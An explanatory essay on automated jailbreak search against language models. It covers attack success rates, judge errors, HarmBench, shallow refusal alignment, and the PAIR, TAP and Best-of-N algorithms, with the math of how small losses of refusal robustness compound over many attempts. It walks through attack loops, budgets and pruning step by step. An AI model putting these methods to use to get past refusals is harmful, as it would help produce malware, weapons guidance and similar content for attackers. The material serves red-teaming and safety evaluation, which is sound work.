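# Iterative jailbreak search and small losses of refusal robustness

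## Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success rates

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware or for help in making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak gets the model to answer such a request anyway, usually by changing its wording. A jailbreak pipeline is a program that automates this. It rewrites or resamples a harmful request and sends each version to the model until the model answers or the program runs out of attempts. Researchers and developers run these pipelines to find weaknesses, which they call automated red teaming, and usually report the outcome as a single percentage, the attack success rate. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how refusal works and how many attempts the program made.

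A language model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the software running the model draws one. Safety training shifts these probabilities. Developers show the model examples of refusals and then reward it for replies they prefer, until it will very probably refuse a harmful request, though some chance of an answer remains. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely one, which is known as greedy decoding. At higher temperatures the model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer the same request on the next. Each harmful request therefore has a per-attempt success probability, p, which depends on the model, the wording and the sampling settings.

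*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across four temperatures. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1% across five runs at temperature 0 and 23.6% across five at temperature 1. In an exploratory analysis, requests of several sentences were somewhat less stable than short ones, while requests containing an obviously harmful word were somewhat more stable than those without one.

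The instability seen in a quarter of harmful requests doesn't mean that each is equally likely to be refused or answered, because many of the changes involve partial answers and some come from the labelling. Two labelling models agreed on only 89% of replies, and Larsen traces at least 9 of the 81 label changes that one model showed at temperature zero to the labeller alone. The instability is also concentrated in certain categories. Nearly nine in ten copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. For most requests p is close to zero, and for a minority it is well above zero.

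### Who attacks, who answers, who decides

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak attempt in three steps. An attacker model turns the harmful request into a prompt. The target model replies to that prompt. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, compares the reply with the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge has to use the original request because an attacker can always get an answer by changing the question until it is harmless.

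Most of these attacks need only black-box access, meaning the attacker sees the text the system returns but not its weights, probabilities or internal states. Any customer of a commercial chatbot has this access.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because ASR measures the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose an attacker tries each of 400 requests 100 times and succeeds exactly once on each of 200 of them. The ASR is 50%, although only 200 of the 40,000 attempts worked. To show the number of attempts, Feng and colleagues write ASR@N for the share of requests that yield at least one success in N attempts, and ASR@1 for the single-attempt rate.

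The judge's mistakes feed straight into the figure. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. With one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their worked example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer. Few studies report their judge's accuracy on each target model separately, so modest gaps between published ASRs deserve some suspicion.

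### HarmBench

A benchmark fixes the list of requests and, ideally, the judge. The one that appears most often in this literature is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The paper identified at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work and showed that one neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's reply, could change the ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes that length at 512 tokens.

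HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, known as behaviours. Its makers wrote them by hand after condensing the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into a single summary. 110 of the requests involve images, and the other 400 are text. "The 400 HarmBench requests" normally refers to the text set, which has 200 standard requests that stand alone, 100 contextual ones that come with a background passage, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation.

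HarmBench uses a classifier that Mazeika and colleagues trained from Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, to judge replies to all requests except those for copyrighted text. The classifier counts a reply as a success if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so malicious code counts even if it does not run. This rule is meant to separate a model's willingness from its competence, which makes a HarmBench score a poor measure of how much damage the answers could do. Copyright requests face a stricter test, in which a program checks whether the protected text appears in the reply. A model can therefore score as safe because it is unable to recite the book.

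By default, HarmBench takes a single reply to each prompt, with greedy decoding. This makes results repeatable but hides p, the probability that the model answers a request on any one sampled try. A request that the model would answer once in a hundred tries at an ordinary temperature normally gets the same result as one it would never answer.

### Direct requests, stored attacks and attacks that adapt

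The easiest test to run sends the benchmark's requests exactly as written. HarmBench includes this as its "Direct Request" baseline, and Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, call it benchmark-only evaluation. It shows how a model responds to people who ask plainly for something harmful, but it no longer distinguishes well between many current models. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used only harder sets of requests because the models they studied had nearly saturated the standard ones.

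A static attack disguises requests in a way that does not depend on the target model. The tester applies one fixed transformation to every request, or works through a stored collection of jailbreak prompts, such as the human-written ones in HarmBench. Every model faces the same prompts, so the results are easy to compare. But a developer can train against a known collection, and a model's resistance to those prompts does not establish that it would resist others.

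Xiong and colleagues define an adaptive attack as a black-box algorithm that iteratively revises the harmful request according to the target's feedback. The best-known examples, PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to revise the request. Adaptive attacks come closest to what a determined person would do, but they also require the most resources. Their results depend on the quality of the attacker model and on the query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may query the target for one request.

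Repetition is separate from adaptation. A tester can send a plain request or a stored jailbreak once or a thousand times. When two studies report different ASRs, the difference may come from the kind of attack, the number of attempts, or both.

### Where in a reply the refusal happens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gave an influential account of what p depends on inside the model when it is small but not zero. Qi and colleagues found that models began their refusals in very uniform ways. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma 7B used a single phrase in 96.7%. They then took the base versions of such models, which have had no safety training, and forced their replies to begin with a refusal phrase. Without the forced opening,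 the Llama base model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. With it, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, because the base model could already complete a refusal but rarely began one.

That suggests a shortcut for safety training, which is to change only the first few words of a reply. Qi and colleagues tested for this by comparing trained and base models token by token on harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The models differed mainly in the first few tokens and behaved much alike after that. They called this shallow safety alignment. It means that a model that begins a reply without refusing is likely to continue answering. Random sampling can produce such an opening, and so can a small change to the model. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat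 rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions for the early tokens had changed the most.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the effect of training stops at the opening of a refusal even though the training examples contain whole refusals. They prove that if the base model, partway through a refusal, already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions at that point is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. This gradient governs how strongly training can adjust the predictions, so as ε shrinks, the model learns almost nothing from the later tokens and the training signal is concentrated at the start. Real base models are less certain than the theorem assumes (the measured probabilities were closer to 0.5 than to 1), so it describes a tendency.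 Lyu and colleagues also argue that how far into a refusal the training reaches is only part of the problem, because a model can be made to stop refusing even after a long and proper start.

The 2024 experiments used small models that are now old, but later models show the same basic pattern. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that once a harmful reply was under way, refusal rates in several open model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing further into the reply, but it too eventually mostly stopped. These tests required control over the beginning of the model's reply, which a black-box attacker often lacks, so they are evidence about the mechanism and not estimates of everyday risk. A more hopeful finding from the same experiments was that the models' internal states still carried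 a clear signal that the text was harmful while the models were writing it. By October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) treated shallowness as an established fact and proposed a defence in which the model assesses the request before it commits to a reply.

Reasoning models are a more complicated case because they write out a chain of thought before replying and could in principle change course there. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several chains of thought for each request and several replies for each chain. The outcome varied much less once the chain was fixed, so the chain does influence refusal. They then examined requests where the outcome changed from one chain to another. In one small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's output), the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model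 refused, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed more gradually.

Ri and colleagues place the decision even earlier. In four open-weight reasoning models, a simple classifier reading the internal state at the first token of the thinking predicted whether the model would eventually refuse or comply with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the chain. I think the two results are compatible, because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose undecided requests for their close analysis and most requests are not undecided. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes exceptions, partly safety-trained reasoning models that keep an internal inclination to refuse through most of their thinking and lose it just before they answer. Still, in many models a short stretch of text near the beginning largely determines whether the model refuses, and anything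 that shifts the probabilities there, even slightly, shifts p.

### Many attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. After 100 attempts the chance that at least one has succeeded is 63%.

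If a model has a p of 1% on each of the 400 HarmBench requests, a benchmark-only run that samples one reply per request would produce about four harmful answers, and the developer might reasonably call the model safe. An attacker with 100 attempts per request would expect harmful answers to about 254 of the requests. Even fairly careful testing can miss a risk of this size, because 20 samples per request, the number Larsen used, would include no harmful answer to a given request about 82% of the time.

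The formula is more a reference point than a forecast. Because p varies between requests, sometimes enormously, the formula applies to one request at a time and not to a benchmark's average. Adaptive attacks deliberately break the independence assumption, since their later attempts are meant to be better than their first. The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts, as real successes do. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of refusals as successes, independently each time, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still show an ASR@100 of 63%.

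Xiong and colleagues claim that a modest loss of refusal robustness at the start of a reply can make existing jailbreak pipelines far more effective, even when the loss looks too small to be alarming if the benchmark's questions are asked directly. Developers often change their models to make them more helpful or cheaper to run, and some of those changes will affect p. How much does a slight increase in p help an attacker who can try many times?

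## PAIR and TAP: search guided by the model's replies

An attacker who can try many times can revise the prompt after each attempt, because the target's reply gives some indication of what to change. Two algorithms from 2023, PAIR and TAP, established the basic approach to this kind of search, and researchers still use both as standard tests. PAIR runs many short sequences of revisions in parallel, while TAP builds a tree of revisions and prunes it as it goes.

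### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. The tester gives the attacker model its instructions and the harmful request, and the program then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt, with a short assessment of how it improves on the earlier ones.
2. The target model replies to the prompt.
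3. The judge decides whether the reply counts as a success.
4. On a success, the program stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise it adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model's record, and the attacker model tries again.

Only the attacker model has access to earlier attempts. The target receives each prompt as a new conversation, so earlier prompts and refusals don't affect its reply.

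One run of this loop is called a stream. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each with at most K attempts, so the query budget is N × K. In their main experiments, Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of up to three attempts, or at most 90 queries per request. The streams share no information, so a near miss in one doesn't help the others.

The judge affects both the search and the reported result, because the search ends when the judge finds a success. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 replies that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88% of cases, but counted 16% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, mainly because it made that mistake on only 7% of the failures, although it missed 47% of the real successes. Each missed success prolongs the search, which gives false positives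 more chances to occur.

### TAP

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found two weaknesses in PAIR. Many of the first prompts in its different streams followed nearly identical strategies, probably because the attacker model starts every stream with the same instructions and an empty record. Most of the prompts had also drifted from the original request, so even a full answer would not have helped the attacker.

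Their algorithm, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), handles both problems by producing several revisions at once and discarding the poor ones. Each round works as follows:

1. **Branching.** The attacker model writes b revisions for every prompt still in the tree, using the record of that branch alone.
2. **First pruning.** An evaluator model deletes revisions that no longer ask for what the original request asked for. The program does this before it sends anything to the target.
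3. **Querying.** The program sends the remaining revisions to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as success and ends the search.
4. **Second pruning.** If more than w prompts remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores.

The search also ends after d rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues set the branching factor b to 4, the width w to 10 and the depth d to 10. The search therefore sends at most 4 × 10 × 10 = 400 queries per request, and the first rounds send fewer than later ones because the tree starts from a single prompt. A PAIR stream is the special case with b = 1 and no pruning.

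*CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) introduced Composition-of-Principles, an algorithm that gives the attacker model a list of human-written rewriting principles to choose from and combine. A judge scores the target's reply and the new prompt's similarity to the original request. The program builds each revision on the best prompt so far, starts again if the similarity falls too low, and stops when the reply reaches a set score or the rounds run out.

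### A worked example

Take a small version of TAP with b = 2, w = 2 and d = 3. The scores below are invented.

| Round | Prompts written | Off-topic, not sent | Queries sent | Scores | Cut for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | none | 2 | prompt 1: 1; prompt 2: 3 | none |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3 | prompt 3: 2; prompt 5: 6; prompt 6: 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 | 2 | prompt 7: 5; prompt 8: 10 | search ends |

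In the first round, the target refuses prompt 1 outright and gives a slightly less firm reply to prompt 2. The search keeps both because they fit within the width. The attacker model then writes prompts 3 and 4 from prompt 1, and prompts 5 and 6 from prompt 2. The evaluator deletes prompt 4 as off-topic. Prompt 3 scores lowest of the remaining three, so the search drops it too, leaving no prompts derived from prompt 1. In the third round, the attacker model revises prompts 5 and 6, and the search stops at prompt 8 without sending prompt 9.

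The program has written ten prompts, sent seven and dropped three branches, two for being off-topic and one for a low score. A published query count would be seven. It would exclude the attacker model's ten drafts and the evaluator's 17 assessments (ten for relevance and seven for the replies), which cost money but are never seen by the target's owner.

The winning line's successive scores of 3, 6 and 10 may not reflect steady improvement. Prompt 8 might have worked just as well if it had been tried first, and the earlier scores might have been noise.

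### The original results

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a benchmark similar to HarmBench. PAIR succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna 13B, an open model with little safety training, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama 2 7B and on none against Anthropic's Claude 2. Successful searches took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target. GCG, an earlier method that needs the target's weights, used about 256,000 queries per request.

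Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 50 requests from a different benchmark, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. These are their results for seven of the nine targets:

| Target | PAIR success rate | PAIR mean queries | TAP success rate | TAP mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
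| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

All of these models are now several generations old, and the figures are of historical interest. The query counts in the two papers also can't be compared directly, because Mehrotra and colleagues average over all requests, including failures, while Chao and colleagues average over successes only.

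The query limits also differed. TAP's was 400, while PAIR's was presumably 60, since PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries against Llama 2 and never succeeded. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged nearly twice PAIR's presumed limit, so some of its advantage on that model could come from making more queries. That explanation works less well for GPT-4 Turbo, where TAP succeeded more often than PAIR with about half as many queries.

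Judging errors account for some of TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4, the judge in this study, counted 13% of failed replies as successes and missed no real successes. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, TAP's lead was 18 points, compared with 40 points in the table.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal shows the attacker model that its last prompt failed. If the target explains its objection or answers part of the request, the reply also gives some information about why the prompt failed. A stock phrase reveals almost nothing beyond the fact that the prompt failed, and the models that Qi and colleagues studied nearly always began their refusals with one.

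*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) identifies the yes-or-no verdict as the main limitation of PAIR and TAP, because it is enough to recognise a jailbreak but cannot show whether one failed prompt came closer than another. The paper's alternative uses the target's token probabilities to measure how likely the model is to begin a compliant reply, which gives a graded signal even when every visible reply is a refusal. But it requires access to probabilities that a black-box attacker does not have, at least for the model that guides the search.

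TAP's scale from 1 to 10 helps guide the search only when the target's replies differ. If the target flatly refuses every prompt and the evaluator gives each a 1, the second pruning step chooses arbitrarily among the tied prompts until the target gives a hedged or partial answer.

This suggests that a small loss of refusal robustness could help an adaptive attacker in two ways. It raises the chance that any one prompt succeeds, and it may produce more partial answers, which the attacker model can use to choose which prompts to develop. A benchmark-only evaluation that counts partial answers as refusals would miss the second effect. That effect follows from how the algorithm works, but its size would have to be measured.

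### Why the attempts are not independent

Adaptive search breaks both assumptions behind the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, a constant p and independent attempts. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt at a request succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

This is exact for any search, but it is hard to use because the later terms depend on everything that has already happened.

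Suppose that p₁ is 5%. If every later attempt also had a 5% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 40% of the time. If feedback raised the chance by five points at each step, so that the tenth attempt had a 50% chance, that figure would be 97%. If the chance stayed at 5% but the ten attempts were five prompts, each sent twice to a target that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the figure would be 23%. Real searches contain both improvement and duplication, so the simple formula can give an estimate that is too low or too high.

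Mehrotra and colleagues observed two kinds of dependence that hurt the attacker. PAIR's opening prompts overlapped, and once an off-topic prompt had entered the attacker model's record, the next was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic too. Chao and colleagues saw something similar in very long streams, where PAIR's performance fell beyond about 50 attempts because the attacker model had got stuck repeating itself.

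Differences between requests also matter. If every request had the same constant p, PAIR's 48% success rate against GPT-4 within 90 attempts would imply a p of about 0.7%, and successful searches would have taken 41 queries on average. Chao and colleagues report an average of 23.7. Successes came early and then became rarer, as one would expect if some requests were much easier than others and most searches still running after 50 queries were for hard requests. Extrapolating from the first few attempts would therefore overestimate the success rate of the last few.

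### Better prompts, more tries and chance

A search can succeed because the attacker model learned from the target's replies and wrote a better prompt, because it tried many different prompts and one happened to work, or because random sampling led the target to answer a prompt it would usually refuse. A success rate alone does not distinguish between these causes, and a developer would need to address each one differently.

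Three runs with equal query budgets would separate the effects of repeated sampling, varied prompts, and feedback from the model's replies. The first would send a single prompt repeatedly, the second would send fresh prompts that ignore the replies, and the third would run the full algorithm. Best-of-N sampling, which resamples without feedback, is close to the second. The original papers include only part of this comparison.

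Random variation in the target's replies probably contributed little to the PAIR and TAP results. Chao and colleagues ran their targets at temperature zero, as did Mehrotra and colleagues where the provider allowed it. The randomness came from the attacker model, which Chao and colleagues ran at temperature 1 to get varied prompts. When a chatbot samples its replies at an ordinary temperature, an attacker can also succeed through chance variation in those replies, which these experiments largely removed.

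Much of PAIR's success comes from trying many prompts. Chao and colleagues found that a stream was most likely to succeed on its first or second attempt, with diminishing returns after that. The first attempt uses no feedback, and the second uses feedback from only one reply. The pattern seems to have lasted, since Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that successful attacks on recent Claude models usually needed only one or two refinements.

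Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts of TAP separately against GPT-4 Turbo, using 50 requests. Without pruning, the success rate fell from 84% to 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The drop in success amounts to only six requests, so the evidence that pruning reduces queries is firmer than the evidence that it raises the success rate. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even though they ran this version 40 times per request and counted any success. This is strong evidence that branching helps, but many of the 40 runs may have ended almost at once, because a search with a single branch has nothing left to revise once it deletes an off-topic prompt.

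Some of the prompts that TAP found also worked on other models. Of 42 that had succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo, 34 succeeded against GPT-4o for the same request, 6 against Claude 3 Opus and none against Llama 2. Chance variation in GPT-4 Turbo's replies could not explain the result for GPT-4o, but easy requests could explain part of it. The test was also lenient, because Mehrotra and colleagues ran the judge ten times on each case and counted a single positive verdict as a success.

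In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how much the judge contributes to PAIR by running it with two fixed attacker models and changing only the judge inside the loop. A separate HarmBench classifier assessed all the replies afterwards. The choice of judge hardly changed the share of requests for which at least one of 25 attempts worked, but better judges gave higher success rates when only the judge's top-ranked prompt was counted. Better judges were therefore better at identifying successful prompts, but did not help the attacker write them. Both attacker models were small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make more use of accurate scores.

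### The strength of the attacker model

In the original PAIR experiments, larger attacker models did not always succeed more often. Against Vicuna, the open model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests as the attacker, Vicuna on 78% and the larger GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it and that it was worse at following the required output format.

Panfilov and colleagues removed the first of these problems by fine-tuning 22 open models until they no longer refused harmful requests. They then tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target with PAIR, TAP and two other attacks, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts each. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. An attacker model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score, with a rank correlation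 of at least 0.84. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. They speculate that persuasion is part of the skill, though these correlations cannot establish that.

For a given target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues express each percentage x as log-odds, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and fit a straight line. The median line across their targets is

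logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79.

When the two models have equal scores, this gives an ASR of 31%. An attacker model that scores 62% against a target that scores 80% would succeed on about 9% of requests. If the scores were reversed, the attacker would succeed on 68%.

The direction of the trend is more reliable than any particular prediction from it. The line describes the median target, and safety training can move a model well away from it. Four early Llama models were so much more robust than their scores predicted that Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median. The absolute values also depend on the set-up, which included the same safety instructions for every target. Mehrotra and colleagues reached a 90% success rate against GPT-4 using a far weaker model, Vicuna 13B, as the attacker.

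The curve helps show how small losses of refusal robustness affect ASR. Suppose a change to the target weakens its refusals enough to add 0.5 to the log-odds of a successful attack. An ASR of 9% would rise to about 14%, while one of 31% would rise to about 43%. The same loss raises ASR more when the attacker is already fairly well matched to the target, so a test with a weak attacker model may understate the effect.

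This also means that an ASR goes out of date even if the target never changes, because stronger open models become available to attackers. This affects evaluations that span several months. Franco used a newer attacker model for the second round of tests because the original one was no longer the strongest available, and cautions that comparing the rounds means comparing attacker and target together.

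## Best-of-N sampling: how a small change per attempt grows with the budget

The attempts in a PAIR or TAP search influence one another, which makes it hard to calculate what a small rise in p is worth to an attacker. A simpler attack avoids this difficulty. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, described a program that repeats three steps for each harmful request:

1. The program makes small random changes to the text of the request, for example to its capitalisation, while keeping it readable.
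2. It sends the changed request to the target model.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is harmful. If it is, the program stops. Otherwise the program goes back to the original request and makes a new random version.

The program stops after N failed attempts. It has no attacker model and keeps no record of earlier attempts, so a refusal doesn't affect what it tries next. Hughes and colleagues built similar versions for images and speech.

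The program draws every attempt in the same way, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N holds for each request as long as the target stays the same and nobody blocks the attacker. Here p is the average success rate over all the random versions of the request. Some versions may almost never work and others may work half the time, but a program that sends each version once succeeds at the average rate.

### What 10,000 attempts found

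Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N on 159 of HarmBench's standard requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each and the targets at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in plain words. Under Best-of-N, the attack success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% on plain requests to 50%. These models are now old, and the scoring was generous in counting incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information, but people checked every reply that the automated judge had flagged.

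The experiments also partly compare repeating one prompt with trying many, which the PAIR and TAP papers did not do. On the three models Hughes and colleagues highlight, sending 500 random versions of a request produced an ASR 3.5 to 22 times as high as sending the unchanged request 500 times at temperature 1. Most of the benefit therefore came from varying the prompt. Setting the target's temperature to zero lowered the full attack's ASR on text by 0.7 to 27.7 points, depending on the model.

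Chance still played a large part in individual successes. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had worked once and sent each another 100 times. At temperature 1, these prompts worked again between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. (The paper's overall averages for this test differ between passages.) The search had found versions far more likely to succeed than the typical one, but most were still more likely to fail than to work.

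### The gain on a single request

Suppose that each attempt at a certain request succeeds with probability 0.1%, and that a change to the model raises this to 0.3%. The formula gives the following chances of at least one success:

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 0.3% | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 26.0% | 16.4 |
| 550 | 42.3% | 80.8% | 38.5 |
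| 1,000 | 63.2% | 95.0% | 31.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1 |

The same change raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points with one attempt and by 38.5 points with 550. It makes no difference with 10,000 attempts, because the attacker would have succeeded anyway.

The peak can be found with a little calculus. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). If a change multiplies p by c, the gain after N attempts is

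e^(−Np) − e^(−cNp).

This is largest when Np = ln c / (c − 1), and its value there is

(1 − 1/c) × c^(−1/(c − 1)).

When p triples (c = 3), the gain peaks at 38.5 percentage points when Np = 0.55, which is about 550 attempts if p starts at 0.1%. The peak gain depends only on c. Doubling p adds at most 25 points, multiplying it by ten at most 70, and raising it by a tenth at most 3.5. If p triples from 0.001% to 0.003%, the peak gain is still 38.5 points, but an attacker needs about 55,000 attempts to reach it.

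The effect therefore depends on the ratio of the new p to the old one. A rise of 0.2 percentage points triples p if it starts at 0.1%. If p starts at 20%, the same rise adds less than half a point to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, whatever the budget. So a loss of refusal robustness that looks negligible can be serious in a model that refuses almost every jailbreak attempt, but the same loss hardly matters in a poorly defended model.

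When a developer's change triples a small p, it also helps attackers about as much as tripling their query budget would, because (1 − 3p)^N is nearly equal to (1 − p)^(3N). A hundred attempts at 0.3% and 300 attempts at 0.1% both give about a 26% chance of at least one success.

An experiment by Hughes and colleagues shows an exchange of this kind, though they changed the attack and not the model. They placed a fixed jailbreak text in front of every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its own, this text produced an ASR of 6.3%. Combined with Best-of-N, it cut the number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 74% from about 6,000 to 274. Multiplying every request's p by 22 would have had the same effect at that point on the curve.

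A benchmark-only evaluation that samples one reply per request would probably miss the tripling from 0.1% to 0.3%. If 400 requests all have this p, the tester should expect 0.4 harmful answers before the change and 1.2 after it, and the weakened model would still get a perfect score 30% of the time. Sampling about 20 replies per request from each version of the model would give the tester roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This takes little compute, but it requires a judge that wrongly flags far fewer than one refusal in a thousand. It also measures p only for the plain wording, and a change to the model might affect the randomly varied versions of a request more or less than the plain one.

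### When requests differ

The calculation so far assumes that the change raises p on every request. Suppose instead that a benchmark has 1,000 requests, each with a p of 0.1%, and that a change makes the model answer two of them every time but doesn't affect the other 998. ASR@1 again rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, but the attacker never gains more than 0.2 points, however many attempts they make, because only two requests have become easier. The rise in ASR@1 alone therefore doesn't tell a developer whether the attacker's gain over many attempts could reach 38.5 points or only 0.2.

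Benchmark requests differ widely in difficulty, as the PAIR results already suggested. If every request had the same p, a value that produced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78% after 10,000 attempts would give only 1.5% after 100, but the measured figure was 41%. Difficulty also depends partly on the request itself, since Hughes and colleagues found that requests were jailbroken in a similar order across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

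Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how such differences shape the overall curve. For a single request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially with N, and they confirmed this request by request in the Best-of-N data. For most models, however, the average over the whole benchmark followed a power law, which falls much more slowly. The share of requests still unbroken is then proportional to N^(−b) for some constant b, so each tenfold increase in the budget removes the same fraction of the remaining requests.

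The hardest requests produce the power law. After N attempts, the requests that remain unbroken are mostly those with a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share falls as N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law in the average requires this concentration of requests near p = 0. This also explains an exception in the original data. The ASR of Meta's Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because the model had no such concentration of nearly impossible requests, and Best-of-N broke every request within its budget.

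The method that Feng and colleagues propose, called SABER, puts these differences into a specific model. It assumes that the p values of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean of the distribution, α / (α + β), is ASR@1. The expected share of unbroken requests after N attempts is exactly

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

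where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The exponent α therefore sets the speed. A small α means that many requests have a p very near zero, and that the ASR climbs slowly. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formula is clear.)

Two models can have the same ASR@1 and very different prospects under search. Here are three invented cases in which a single attempt succeeds on 1% of requests:

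| Attempts | Every request has p = 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

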